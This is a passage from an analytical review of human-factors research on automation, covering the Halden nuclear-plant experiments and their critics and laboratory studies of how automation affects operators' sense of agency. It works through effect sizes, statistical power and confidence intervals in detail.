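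An earlier experiment, in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, did vary the automation of operating procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80) but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The degrees of freedom are consistent with only six participants working under three conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in their summary table, but say elsewhere in the same slides that most were engineers. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

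The most direct test took place at Halden in 2002. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that eight licensed crews of three carried out realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator. Each crew worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, one of them manual.

The scenario began with a periodic test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Over about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed properly. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close it off with another valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, in which the relief system helped keep the plant safe. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again. Each time, the crew had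 to deal with the stuck valve quickly to limit the loss of coolant. Four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, were randomly assigned to the four degrees of automation.

After the scenario ended, operators rated how important various readings, such as pressures or temperatures, had been to its course. The researchers compared these ratings with those of experts to measure situation awareness. Operators also rated their workload, how well they and the automation worked together, and how difficult it was to carry out the procedures.

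| Measure | What happened as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference |
| Task performance | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Rose: F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Got worse: F(3,63) = 14.69 |
| Rated difficulty from being out of the loop | Got worse: F(3,63) = 5.12 |

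The rise in situation awareness attracted the most attention because it contradicts the lumberjack effect, while the other null results only fail to support it. Jamieson and Skraaning call it a large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.30. That figure comes from a test for a steady, straight-line rise across the four degrees of automation. The overall comparison gives a much lower one:

(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

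The straight-line test is reasonable for a theory that predicts a steady change. But the overall result only just reaches the usual threshold of p = .05, so it is only modest evidence that automation improved awareness. The case for doubt would be stronger if it rested on the narrower observation that there was no sign of the predicted loss.

### Whether it was a proper test

Replying in the same issue, Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professionals but argued that the experiment could not settle the matter, mainly because a valve had failed while the procedure system worked as designed. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice. A more capable procedure system might well help a crew deal better with a broken valve, so the absence of harm would be no surprise.

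In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and they use aviation accidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, a sensor sent false data to flight-control software, which then pushed the aircraft's nose down, as it was programmed to do. It would be odd to say that the automation had not failed. Jamieson and Skraaning call such cases systemic failures, as distinct from elementary failures, in which a component or program breaks down, and breakdowns in interaction, as when software enters a mode that the operator does not know about.

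The article drew fifteen commentaries, and several accepted or extended the wider definition. One commentator who agreed with most of the earlier objections to the experiment still thought a stuck valve was representative of many automation failures. That seems right, since a controller whose software sends an aircraft the wrong way has the same problem whether the fault is in the program or the radar.

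However, the valve was a fairly mild example. When it stuck, the procedure system could not continue because the conditions for the next step were not met, and that gave the operators a reason to look for a fault. The software in the 737 MAX kept acting on false data, which is probably much harder to deal with. Even on the wider definition, the experiment does not show how crews would cope with a highly automated system that keeps running but does the wrong thing.

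Laboratory experiments have a similar problem. One of the commentaries used Jamieson and Skraaning's categories to sort 93 automation failures from studies of automated driving, and found only two studies with systemic failures. Another commentator observed that participants usually face a fixed number of randomly occurring failures, so they have little chance to learn when the automation is likely to go wrong. Operators at work can learn this, and the same commentator had seen people in aviation and defence develop a detailed understanding of when they would need to step in. None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual experimental practice as representative of real work.

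Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of situation awareness. They object that an operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is what she needs to know in an emergency. She may also have worked out what was important by the end of the scenario, even if she didn't understand the situation when she needed to. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that crews had to keep in mind throughout, so operators were not trying to recall an isolated event. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had counted errors as indirect evidence of lost awareness, and thought it inconsistent to object to their own measure. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that their measure captures what an operator knows at the moment of failure.

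The lumberjack effect is also a claim about a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure, but the experiment did not measure routine performance separately. It isn't clear which of the two its performance result represents, because Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table lists it under routine performance, whereas the 2020 article treats it as performance after a failure.

### What a null result can support

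The experiment had only eight crews, and so only eight results per condition for each measure of crew performance. It might have missed a real difference, and Wickens and colleagues argue that anyone who claims there is no effect should report statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), conceding that power may have been somewhat low. They added data from two more scenarios and repeated the analysis. Automation again had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), and they put the power of this analysis at .94.

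A power of .94 makes the null result considerably more informative, but that figure applies to an effect of a particular size. An experiment that would almost certainly detect a large effect can easily miss a small one. In an emergency, a delay of a few seconds might matter yet be too small to detect with eight crews. Adding scenarios gives a better picture of how these crews behave, but the sample is still eight crews.

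A commentator in 2024 suggested Bayesian statistics as a better way to support a null result. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If it is 10 in favour of no effect, the data are ten times as likely if automation makes no difference as they are under a stated alternative. If it is close to 1, the data hardly favour either hypothesis. A non-significant p-value doesn't distinguish these two situations. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the answer depends on what researchers assume beforehand about the likely size of the effect, and that the field might replace one flawed method with another. The answer does depend on those assumptions, but researchers can report results for several of them so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes.

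The two sides also disagree about how much null results count against the lumberjack effect. Its defenders say that automation makes failures of awareness more likely, not inevitable, so a few experiments that don't find the effect prove little. They add that such failures do happen to experienced people. In a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, one commentator classed 58% as involving lost awareness or an operator out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model makes a general prediction about the effects of more automation, and that its supporters should either demonstrate those effects in realistic settings or narrow the prediction.

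On this last point, Jamieson and Skraaning have the better argument. The accidents show that experienced crews can lose track of automated systems, so the problem is not limited to students. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which crews with the same automation noticed the problem in time, and it does not compare aircraft with more and less automation. It therefore can't show that the risk rises with each increase in automation, which is what a designer needs to know.

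### Whether workplaces have levels of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that a prediction about "more automation" is only useful if people can say which of two workplaces has more of it. This objection applies directly to research on the sense of control.

Ranking conditions by level of automation was easy in the aircraft experiment, because each condition automated everything the previous one did and one thing more. It is harder in a real cockpit, where pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that don't form a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had introduced policies with strictly defined levels of automation. Several of the airlines dropped these policies after gaining experience with them. Software developers for oil drilling had a similar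 experience. At a workshop in 2014, a speaker who had reviewed the standard lists of levels asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

The Halden researchers also had trouble classifying work by its level of automation. For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by measuring how often automatic devices acted, how long they were active, and how often operators had to do the devices' work by hand. Different formulas produced different rankings, and the two researchers could justify almost any classification by their choice of formula. They wondered whether the level of automation was "an abstraction without root in reality".

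Some systems automate everything another system does and more, so they can be ranked by level of automation without a formula. An air traffic control centre clearly increases automation when it replaces software that proposes headings with software that also sends them. The laboratory findings on the sense of control can be used to predict the effect of that change, but not the difference between a pilot who engages the automatic throttle and flies the heading by hand and one who does the opposite. If many choices in real workplaces are like the pilot's, the findings may be correct and still be of little use in predicting the effects of those choices.

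### What the precedent means for the sense of control

None of these studies is known to have measured the sense of agency. The meta-analysis covers task performance, workload and situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning describe measures that include ratings of cooperation and difficulty, but nothing that they call agency or felt control. So even if the lumberjack effect were absent from nuclear control rooms, operators might still feel less in control as automation increases.

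Eighteen experiments by different researchers supported the lumberjack effect, and it had an obvious explanation, that people pay less attention to what a machine does for them. Yet after a realistic test and several rounds of argument, Wickens and colleagues themselves called its application to complex work an open question. Anyone who assumes that the result of the aircraft experiment, which had thirteen participants, holds for working controllers should be able to explain why that assumption is better justified.

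Felt control may, however, transfer more easily than performance. The lumberjack effect predicts how people act when something goes wrong, which also depends on their training, procedures and colleagues. Any of these could make up for a loss of awareness. The laboratory findings on agency concern what people experience while the automation is working normally, so the argument about what counts as a failure doesn't affect them unless someone claims that a loss of felt control leads to worse takeovers.

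The operators' ratings offer some support for this answer. As automation increased, they reported working less well with the system and having more difficulty with the procedures. The effect on rated cooperation was the largest in the experiment (partial eta squared = 0.41). Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the automation was unfamiliar to the operators, who may also have disliked it or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. These are good reasons for caution, and poor cooperation with a machine is not the same as a weak sense of having caused what it does. Still, licensed operators in a realistic setting had a worse experience as automation increased, while their measured performance did not get worse. If felt control behaves the same way, it would weaken with more automation, as in the laboratory, but measured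 performance would not decline with it.

The experiment also fits poorly with the conjecture by Berberian and colleagues that people lose situation awareness because they lose their sense of agency. The operators' ratings of the automation got worse as their scores for situation awareness rose. Perhaps the conjecture is wrong for people with this much training, or the operators' sense of agency never fell, or the contested measure of awareness missed a real decline. The researchers could have narrowed this down by also asking operators, at the end of each scenario, how far they felt they had caused what happened.

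## Whether the findings agree from one laboratory task to the next

Laboratory experiments need to agree on a finding before anyone can ask whether it holds for working operators. If automation weakens the sense of control in one task and strengthens it in another, someone planning a control room has two conflicting predictions and no obvious way to choose between them. In the aircraft experiment, people felt less in control the more the machine did, but experiments with other tasks complicate that result.

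Laboratory studies of the sense of control have used different tasks. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, had people hit targets with a mouse while a computer helped them aim. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer corrected their errors. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, used a simpler task, in which participants pressed a key and heard a tone. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, asked people to avoid a drifting cloud of dots, sometimes by following a system's choice. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, paid people to inflate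 balloons on a screen without bursting them. The last two studies varied both how much the machine did and how reliable it was.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | What changed | Measure | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft experiment | 13 laboratory staff | Avoid another aircraft | Machine chose, set and engaged the heading | Interval estimates, ratings | Fell as the machine did more |
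| Coyle and colleagues | Mouse users | Hit targets | Computer drew the pointer to the target | Interval estimates | Held up at first, then fell |
| Ueda and colleagues | 60 adults, 30 per experiment | Track a target | Computer reduced tracking errors | Ratings | Rose with a little help, fell with 95% or more |
| Zanatto and colleagues | 180 people, online | Trigger a tone | Computer prompted the keypress, or replaced it | Interval reproduction | Fell at each step |
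| Chen and Zhang, second experiment | 43 undergraduates | Inflate balloons | Computer set the key, the moment and the start | Ratings | Fell at each step |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | 34 adults | Avoid a cloud of dots | System chose the direction | Interval estimates | Rose, but only if the system hid its confidence |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | The same 34 | The same | System chose correctly more often | Interval estimates | Fell, but only if the system showed its confidence |
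| Chen and Zhang, third experiment | 51 undergraduates | Inflate balloons | System gave a warning more often | Ratings | Rose |

### When a machine's help makes people feel more in control

In the pointing task, the computer helped participants by pulling the cursor toward each target, with four levels of help from none to very obvious. Hitting the target caused a beep after a random delay, and participants estimated the length of the delay. Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, reports that people kept their sense of agency up to a certain level of help and lost some of it beyond that, even though the computer had correctly identified the target they wanted. He suggests that there may be a tipping point below which a computer can improve performance with little loss of agency, but says that the idea needs replication.

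The joystick experiments tested for such a point more closely. Participants tried to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed width, while the computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage. If a participant's joystick would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, the screen showed it 67 pixels away with 33% automation, 10 with 90%, and 5 with 95%. Under full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. Participants, who had not been told about the automation, rated from 1 to 7 after each trial how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

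Ueda and colleagues found that ratings of control were higher with 33% automation than with none. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, ratings did not differ significantly from those without automation, and at 95% and 100% they were lower. The researchers conclude that the sense of agency rose with automation and began to decline above 90%, but their results show only a rise at 33% and a clear loss at 95%. Between those levels, felt control may have stayed steady or slowly declined from its peak.

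The rise and the fall both make sense if people judge their control by how well things are going and by how closely events follow their actions. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews studies that fit the first part of this explanation, in which people felt strong agency after reaching a goal even when the details of the movement did not match their predictions. A little automation visibly improves the tracking and barely weakens the link between hand and cursor. At 95%, there is little left to improve, and the hand has almost no effect on the cursor. Participants' own aim also strayed further from the target as automation increased, probably because they could no longer see their mistakes on the screen. In a follow-up analysis, Ueda and colleagues found that ratings of control were lower when the gap between the participants' own tracking and the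 displayed tracking was larger.

If this explanation is right, the turning point depends on the task. Ueda and colleagues give the example of a tanker, which responds so slowly that its crew can't easily predict the result of a command. The crew would find it harder to notice that the ship was not following their commands, and might keep their sense of agency at levels of automation above 90%. The 90% figure would then not apply to a ship or a control room, although the reasoning behind it might.

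Help from a computer seems able to raise the sense of agency even when people know about it, as operators of automated systems do. These participants did not know, but Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which the help had this effect even after researchers had told participants about it.

The results of the pointing task are harder to explain this way. Help made that task easier too, but Coyle and colleagues report only that people kept their sense of agency with a moderate amount of help, not that it increased. The results may differ because Coyle and colleagues inferred agency from estimates of time, while Ueda and colleagues asked for ratings. Doing well may affect people's judgement of their agency more than their feeling of it. Didion and colleagues also found that the judgement and the feeling can differ when a computer acts on a person's instruction.

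Assistance from robots can also raise or lower the sense of agency, and the fall doesn't always come at the same level of assistance. In *Swarm UIs*, a set of three experiments on interfaces made of many small robots, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) compared nine levels of assistance. More assistance went with less agency, whether the task was easy or difficult. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), agency ratings also fell as a robot became more autonomous, but mostly in the middle of the scale, with little difference between levels near either end. In the joystick task, ratings didn't drop until near the top of the scale.

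*Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a different way of dividing the work with a swarm, in which the user's hand set where the swarm went and how it behaved while the individual robots took up their own positions. On the most demanding task, which combined several kinds of control, participants felt more agency with this controller than with the comparison controller. On two simpler tasks there was no difference. Some participants said in interviews that they could think about where the swarm was going instead of about individual robots. Supervisors may likewise be glad to hand over details if they keep the decisions they care about. This would also explain why how much a machine does is a poor guide to how people will feel about it.

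### Which part of the action matters

Participants could not do the tone task well or badly, so the computer could hardly have raised their sense of agency by improving their performance. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, a second pressed it after an alert from the computer, and a third watched the computer trigger the tone. Everyone then reproduced the delay before the tone by pressing the space bar twice. On average, the first group's reproductions were 29 milliseconds too short, the second group's were 31 milliseconds too long, and the third group's were 84 milliseconds too long.

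On the usual interpretation, agency weakened at both steps, and an alert alone caused the first loss. But the reproductions varied widely, with standard deviations of 367 to 413 milliseconds. The groups also consisted of different people, so a general habit of making long reproductions would not cancel out as it did in the aircraft experiment.

Zanatto and colleagues also had participants remember letters during the task. In the group that waited for an alert, remembering eight letters instead of two lengthened the reproduced interval by 59 milliseconds, almost exactly the difference between this group and the one that pressed freely. Memory load had no such effect in the other groups. If the result is reliable, an operator's sense of control could depend as much on what else she has to remember as on a change in the automation, so it could differ between two control rooms with the same software.

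Chen and Zhang divided an action into finer parts. In their second experiment, a balloon kept growing once inflation had begun, and participants could stop it at any time. The conditions differed in how much of the start was automated. With no automation, participants chose which key to press and when. In the second condition, the computer specified the key. In the third, it also specified the moment, giving participants two seconds to respond. In the fourth, it started the inflation itself. After each balloon, participants rated how much control they had felt over the inflation on a 7-point scale.

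Average ratings fell by 0.54 points (from 5.12 to 4.58) when the computer chose the key, by another 0.48 (to 4.10) when it also chose the moment, and by only 0.33 more (to 3.77) when it also pressed the key. Like the aircraft result, this suggests that agency depends on more than the final movement. The drops are hard to compare, though, because the computer took over the parts in a fixed order. Losing the keypress might matter more to someone who would lose the choice of key and moment along with it.

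The timing result also conflicts with a 2023 experiment by Zanatto's group. According to Chen and Zhang's summary, limiting what people did, or whether they did it, reduced their sense of agency in that experiment, but limiting when they did it had no significant effect. Chen and Zhang say they replicated this work. They did replicate the general decline, but they also found a loss of agency when timing was limited.

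A message before every trial told participants which condition they were in. Wen and colleagues point out that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their experience is the same. This tendency could partly explain why ratings changed in regular steps across conditions, both here and in the aircraft experiment.

The study with dots, which Berberian himself co-wrote, conflicts most directly with the aircraft experiment. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right among others moving at random, and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In some trials they chose the direction, and in others the system marked the key they had to press. A sound followed, and participants estimated the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. The final movement was the same whether the participant or the system had chosen, as in the most informative comparison in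 the aircraft experiment.

Participants in the aircraft experiment gave longer estimates when the machine had chosen. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' experiment, participants gave shorter estimates when the system had chosen without showing how confident it was. In trials without that information, they underestimated the delay by an average of 156 milliseconds when the system had chosen and 121 milliseconds when they had chosen themselves. When the system showed its confidence, who had chosen made no significant difference. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how confident the system is rely on other information, such as how much the system is doing. That might explain why the level of automation mattered only when the system didn't show its confidence, but not why more automation went with stronger binding.

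The choice between ratings and time estimates may explain some of the disagreements, but not all of them, because experiments that used the same kind of measure also disagree. Automation lowered agency, as measured by time estimates, in the aircraft and tone tasks but raised it in this one. Ratings of agency rose in one task and fell in others.

### Whether unreliable machines leave people feeling more in control

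The two studies that tested how automation's reliability affects the sense of control found opposite effects. This effect matters a great deal for applying laboratory findings to workplaces, because operators usually work with automation that is sometimes wrong.

In the dots task, reliability meant how often the system chose the correct direction. The least reliable system did worse than the participants, the middle one about as well and the most reliable one better. Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, but the difference was significant only when the system showed its confidence as a score out of 100. In those trials, participants underestimated the delay by 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 121 with the most reliable. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people put more effort into a task when they can't depend on the machine,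 and so feel more in control.

In Chen and Zhang's third experiment, a system sometimes flashed a warning before a balloon burst. The system's reliability, meaning the chance that a warning would appear at all, was 80%, 50% or 20%, and the screen showed participants which it was before each balloon. Average ratings of agency were 3.91 at 80% reliability, 3.72 at 50% and 3.46 at 20%.

Chen and Zhang explain the conflict by the kind of error the system made, but their explanation doesn't fit the dots task that Vantrepotte and colleagues used. In Chen and Zhang's experiment the system made misses, failing to warn when it should have, while they say that the dots task varied false alarms. Human factors research does suggest that people react differently to misses and false alarms. But the system in the dots task did not raise alarms. It chose left or right, and an unreliable system chose the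 wrong direction more often, which is neither a miss nor a false alarm.

Another possible explanation is that people make more of the decisions themselves when a system is unreliable. In the dots task, participants could ignore the system's advice when they had a free choice, but had to follow it when the system chose. If making more of the decisions strengthened agency, unreliability should have strengthened it mainly in the free choices. Vantrepotte and colleagues report no significant difference in the effect of unreliability between free and imposed choices, though a real difference could have gone undetected.

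Reliability also meant something quite different in the two tasks. The warning came when a balloon had reached between 45% and 55% of its capacity. If it appeared at pump 30, the balloon could hold at least

30 / 0.55 = 54.5 pumps

and a participant who understood this could safely let it grow to 54. Without a warning, all she knew at the start was that it would burst somewhere between pump 20 and pump 80. A more reliable system therefore gave participants more actual control over their earnings, and it would be surprising if they hadn't noticed. At 20% reliability, the system mostly did nothing. The experiment could just as well be described as one in which more help raised the sense of agency, as a little help did in the joystick task.

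That can't be the whole explanation, because reliable advice was useful in the dots task too, yet binding was not stronger when performance was better. When participants chose for themselves, they were correct 83% of the time with the most reliable system and 78% with the least reliable.

The two studies also measured agency at different moments. Participants in the dots task estimated the delay before they learned whether they had avoided the cloud, while those in the balloon task gave their ratings after they knew the outcome. If people take success as a sign that they were in control, a helpful system could raise ratings given afterwards without affecting estimates made beforehand.

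The remaining explanation, and probably the most important, is that the measures capture different things. Vantrepotte and colleagues left out ratings of agency because they thought that reporting a feeling of control might lead participants to rate the system as more acceptable. In their discussion, they treat binding as a sign of how much effort people think they should put into the task. That can easily differ from how much control people feel they have. For example, a controller whose software keeps making mistakes may concentrate hard all day and feel barely in control.

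A single experiment could largely settle whether the findings on reliability conflict. Researchers could ask for both a time estimate and a rating in each task, with the rating before the outcome in half the trials and after it in the rest. If the two measures moved in opposite directions within the same task, the findings would not really conflict. Until someone does this, we can't predict from laboratory findings whether operators will feel more or less in control when their employer replaces an unreliable system with a better one.

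### Whether feeling in control changes what people do

Several experiments have looked for links between the sense of agency and performance, acceptance or caution. Most found some link, but it is much less clear that the sense of agency was responsible.

In two experiments published in 2018 as *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft. When participants received messages about what the system would do next, they performed better and accepted the system more readily. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that their sense of agency increased too. This is the most encouraging result so far for designers, because the task involved supervision and the messages are easy to add.

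But a message about the next action is useful in itself. A person who knows that the aircraft is about to turn left can check the traffic on the left, whether or not she feels responsible for the turn. The messages may have improved performance directly and strengthened the sense of agency as a by-product. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen the sense of agency without giving people useful information, and see whether performance still improved.

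In a conference poster on simulated autonomous driving, *Sense of Agency in Human–AI Interaction*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) report that an indirect measure of agency was highest when the car explained both its immediate intention and its longer-term one. This supports the idea that explanations strengthen agency, but it does not show what drivers then do differently.

The evidence on acceptance is mixed. In the dots task, participants rated a system as slightly more satisfactory when it displayed its confidence (60 out of 100, compared with 55 when it didn't). But they rated the least reliable system, which produced the strongest binding, at 39 and the most reliable at 74. If binding measures agency, participants disliked the system that gave them the most agency. Vantrepotte and colleagues respond that acceptance is closer to the experience of control than binding is. That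 may be true, but it weakens the case for using binding to measure that experience.

#### Risk-taking and what a mediation analysis can prove

Chen and Zhang make the strongest claim about behaviour, concluding that automation made people more cautious and did so entirely by weakening their sense of agency. Each pump of a balloon earned the participant a little money, but a burst balloon paid nothing, so they measured risk-taking by the number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. In the second experiment, participants averaged 20.5 pumps when the computer started the balloon, 21.2 when it specified the key and the moment, and 21.7 when it specified only the key.

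The second conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much agency changes with automation and how much the number of pumps changes with agency when automation stays the same. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of automation's effect that is supposed to run through agency. This was −0.44 pumps for each additional level of automation. Agency ratings fell by about 0.45 points per level, so each additional point of agency corresponded to roughly one more pump. The direct effect, the part that remains, was not significant.

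The evidence is weakest for the link between the sense of agency and pumping. Chen and Zhang assigned the level of automation at random, so nothing participants felt or did could have affected it. But participants reported their sense of agency after each balloon, when they had already decided how far to pump. Letting a balloon grow large and getting the money may have made them feel in control, in which case pumping affected agency rather than the reverse.

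The analysis also pooled the trials of all participants. A confident participant might always give a rating of 6 and pump 25 times, while a cautious one might always give a rating of 3 and pump 18 times. Neither changes her behaviour because she feels more or less in control, but in the pooled data, higher ratings would still go with more pumps.

The averages also fit the proposed mechanism poorly. Participants felt most in control when they chose both which key to press and when to press it, and the largest rise in ratings came with the step to this condition. If agency were driving the risks people took, its effect should have been easiest to see here, yet Chen and Zhang found no significant difference in pumping between this condition and any other.

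More pumps also may not always have meant more risk. In the third experiment, participants pumped more times with the more reliable warning system (37.4, compared with 32.5 with the least reliable), but did not burst significantly more balloons. They may have made good use of the warnings, just as a driver can go faster on a well-lit road without necessarily taking a bigger risk.

Chen and Zhang themselves cite driving research in which high automation led people to take more risks, apparently from overconfidence. The conflict matters because designers would respond differently to each result. If a stronger sense of agency makes people bolder, designers who restore it could make some jobs more dangerous.

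### What the tasks have in common

The most consistent finding is that people feel less agency at the last step, when the machine takes over the action itself. They felt less agency when the computer triggered the tone than when it only prompted them to do so, and less when it started the balloon than when it told them which key to press and when. Ratings in the aircraft experiment also dropped when the machine engaged the heading by itself. These tasks have little in common, and the researchers measured agency with both ratings and reproduced intervals. In the joystick experiments, ratings were also lowest under full automation, even though participants were still moving the joystick.

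People can keep a sense of agency even when their actions have no effect. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They told participants that in some trials the circle would stop by itself, whatever they did, and it did so in 90 of every 105 trials. Participants still rated their agency over stopping the circle at about 5.9 out of 10 in those trials, compared with 6.8 when the key worked. The rating rose to 6.1 if the circle flashed when they pressed the key, although the flash had nothing to do with the braking. Participants didn't know which trials were automatic, whereas an air traffic controller can usually tell whether she or the software sent a heading. Even so, the result suggests that people who keep pressing keys may overestimate their influence.

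Much less is certain when a person and a machine share the work, as they do in many operators' jobs. Moderate help from the machine raised, lowered or did not change people's sense of control, depending on the task. At work, control can also pass back and forth during a single episode, while most of these experiments kept the division of control fixed for each trial. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) used a driving simulator with 33 participants to examine how such transitions affect drivers' sense of agency, trust and perception of danger. A Level 3 car drives itself, but the driver must take over when asked.

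For an air traffic control centre, the laboratory results therefore support one prediction fairly well. If software that proposes headings starts sending them without waiting for a click, controllers should on average feel less in control of what the aircraft do. The results give no comparable guidance on introducing proposals where controllers now work without them, or on making the proposals more accurate.

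## What small samples can and cannot show

The aircraft experiment had thirteen participants, who all did the same task on the same equipment in one laboratory. The small sample limits what the experiment can show, but the lack of variety in task and setting is a stronger reason to doubt that the results apply to working controllers. Testing another thousand people at the same two screens would hardly help predict what happens in a control room.

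### What thirteen people are enough for

Berberian and colleagues compared each participant with herself, and an invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose that people's average estimates have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds in each of two conditions. Suppose also that a person's two averages have a correlation of 0.8, because people who give long estimates in one condition mostly do so in the other. The differences between each person's two averages then vary much less:

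300 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 190 milliseconds

The standardised effect in such a comparison is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With thirteen people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the conventional target for power, only if the standardised effect is at least about 0.85. In the example, that is a difference of 0.85 × 190 = 161 milliseconds. With different people in each condition, an experimenter would need about 110 participants to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

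Thirteen people can be enough to detect a large effect. Power is only 38% for a standardised effect of 0.5 and about 17% for 0.3, so a null result from thirteen people would be very weak evidence against effects of those sizes.

The effect in the aircraft experiment was evidently large. F for the time estimates was 26.15, and with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom it has to exceed only 2.87 to be significant at the usual threshold. Participants also responded similarly. Berberian and colleagues calculated each person's correlation between time estimates and ratings of agency across the four levels of automation. These correlations averaged −0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.105. In a sample of thirteen, no value can lie more than 12/√13 = 3.33 standard deviations from the average, so even the weakest correlation must have been about −0.49 or stronger. All thirteen participants therefore tended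 to give longer estimates at the levels where they felt less agency.

### Why significant results from small studies are often too large

A paired comparison with thirteen people is significant only if the observed standardised effect is at least 2.18/√13 = 0.60. If the true effect is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction overstates it. Over many such experiments, the significant results would average about 0.86, roughly 70% too high. Journals that favour significant results therefore tend to publish estimates that are too large.

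In *Intentional Binding*, Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) planned their experiment on the basic binding effect around a smaller effect than two earlier experiments had found. Those experiments, with 36 and 40 people, gave standardised effects of 0.82 and 0.68, while preliminary data from a student's thesis gave 0.47. Gutzeit and colleagues expected their distracting stimuli to weaken the effect, so they assumed an effect of 0.5. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power requires about 33 people, and they tested 40.

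The main aircraft result was so far past the significance threshold that selection for significance can have inflated it only slightly. Selection can also occur when researchers try several tasks or analyses and report the one with the clearest result. Nothing suggests that Berberian and colleagues did this, but their article doesn't mention a preregistered plan, which would have made it easy to check.

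### A confidence interval for the aircraft result

If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. Berberian and colleagues reported a partial eta squared of 0.69 for the effect of automation on time estimates, but gave no interval. Readers can calculate one from the F statistic by excluding the true effect sizes that would make the observed F surprising.

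The noncentrality parameter, λ, expresses the size of a true effect relative to the noise in the experiment. If λ were about 34, an F of 26.15 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If λ were about 133, an F of 26.15 or less would be equally rare. Dividing λ by λ + 3 + 36 + 1 converts these limits to partial eta squared:

34 / (34 + 40) = 0.46

133 / (133 + 40) = 0.77

The reported value is 0.69, and the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.77. The whole interval is well above zero, but the pattern common to all participants might account for less than half of the variation rather than more than two thirds. The reported value is in the upper part of the interval partly because this statistic tends to be too high in small samples.

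An interval in milliseconds would be more useful to a designer. Berberian and colleagues plotted the average estimates without listing them, so calculating one takes some assumptions. Suppose that the four averages were equally spaced, with a difference D between the lowest and highest levels of automation, and that the differences between any two levels varied equally across people. The mean square for automation, the top half of the F ratio, is then 13 × (5/9) × D² / 3 = 2.41D². Dividing it by 26.15 gives the error term, 0.092D², and the standard error of a difference between two levels is

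√(2 × 0.092D² / 13) = 0.119D

With 36 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors, or 0.24D, on either side of the estimate. If D were 500 milliseconds, the interval for the whole range of automation would be about 380 to 620 milliseconds, which is fairly precise.

The estimate is much less precise for a single step. One third of 500 is 167, and the margin is still 121, so the interval runs from about 46 to 287 milliseconds. An employer who wants to know what happens when controllers accept headings instead of choosing them needs the effect of one or two steps, not the whole range. The experiment indicates the direction of that change well but gives only a rough idea of its size.

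Small samples are also poor at showing that two groups differ. Suppose thirteen novices show a standardised effect of 0.8, which is significant, and thirteen controllers show one of 0.4, which is not. The difference of 0.4 has a standard error of roughly √(1/13 + 1/13) = 0.39, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.2. The two groups might respond identically, or the controllers might respond more strongly, so these results don't show that the finding fails to transfer to controllers. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) makes the same point about studies of whether binding depends on distance, where a significant result at one distance and a non-significant one at another do not establish a difference.

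Berberian and colleagues did test one such difference directly, between the effects of automation at different delays (F(6,72) = 8.46).

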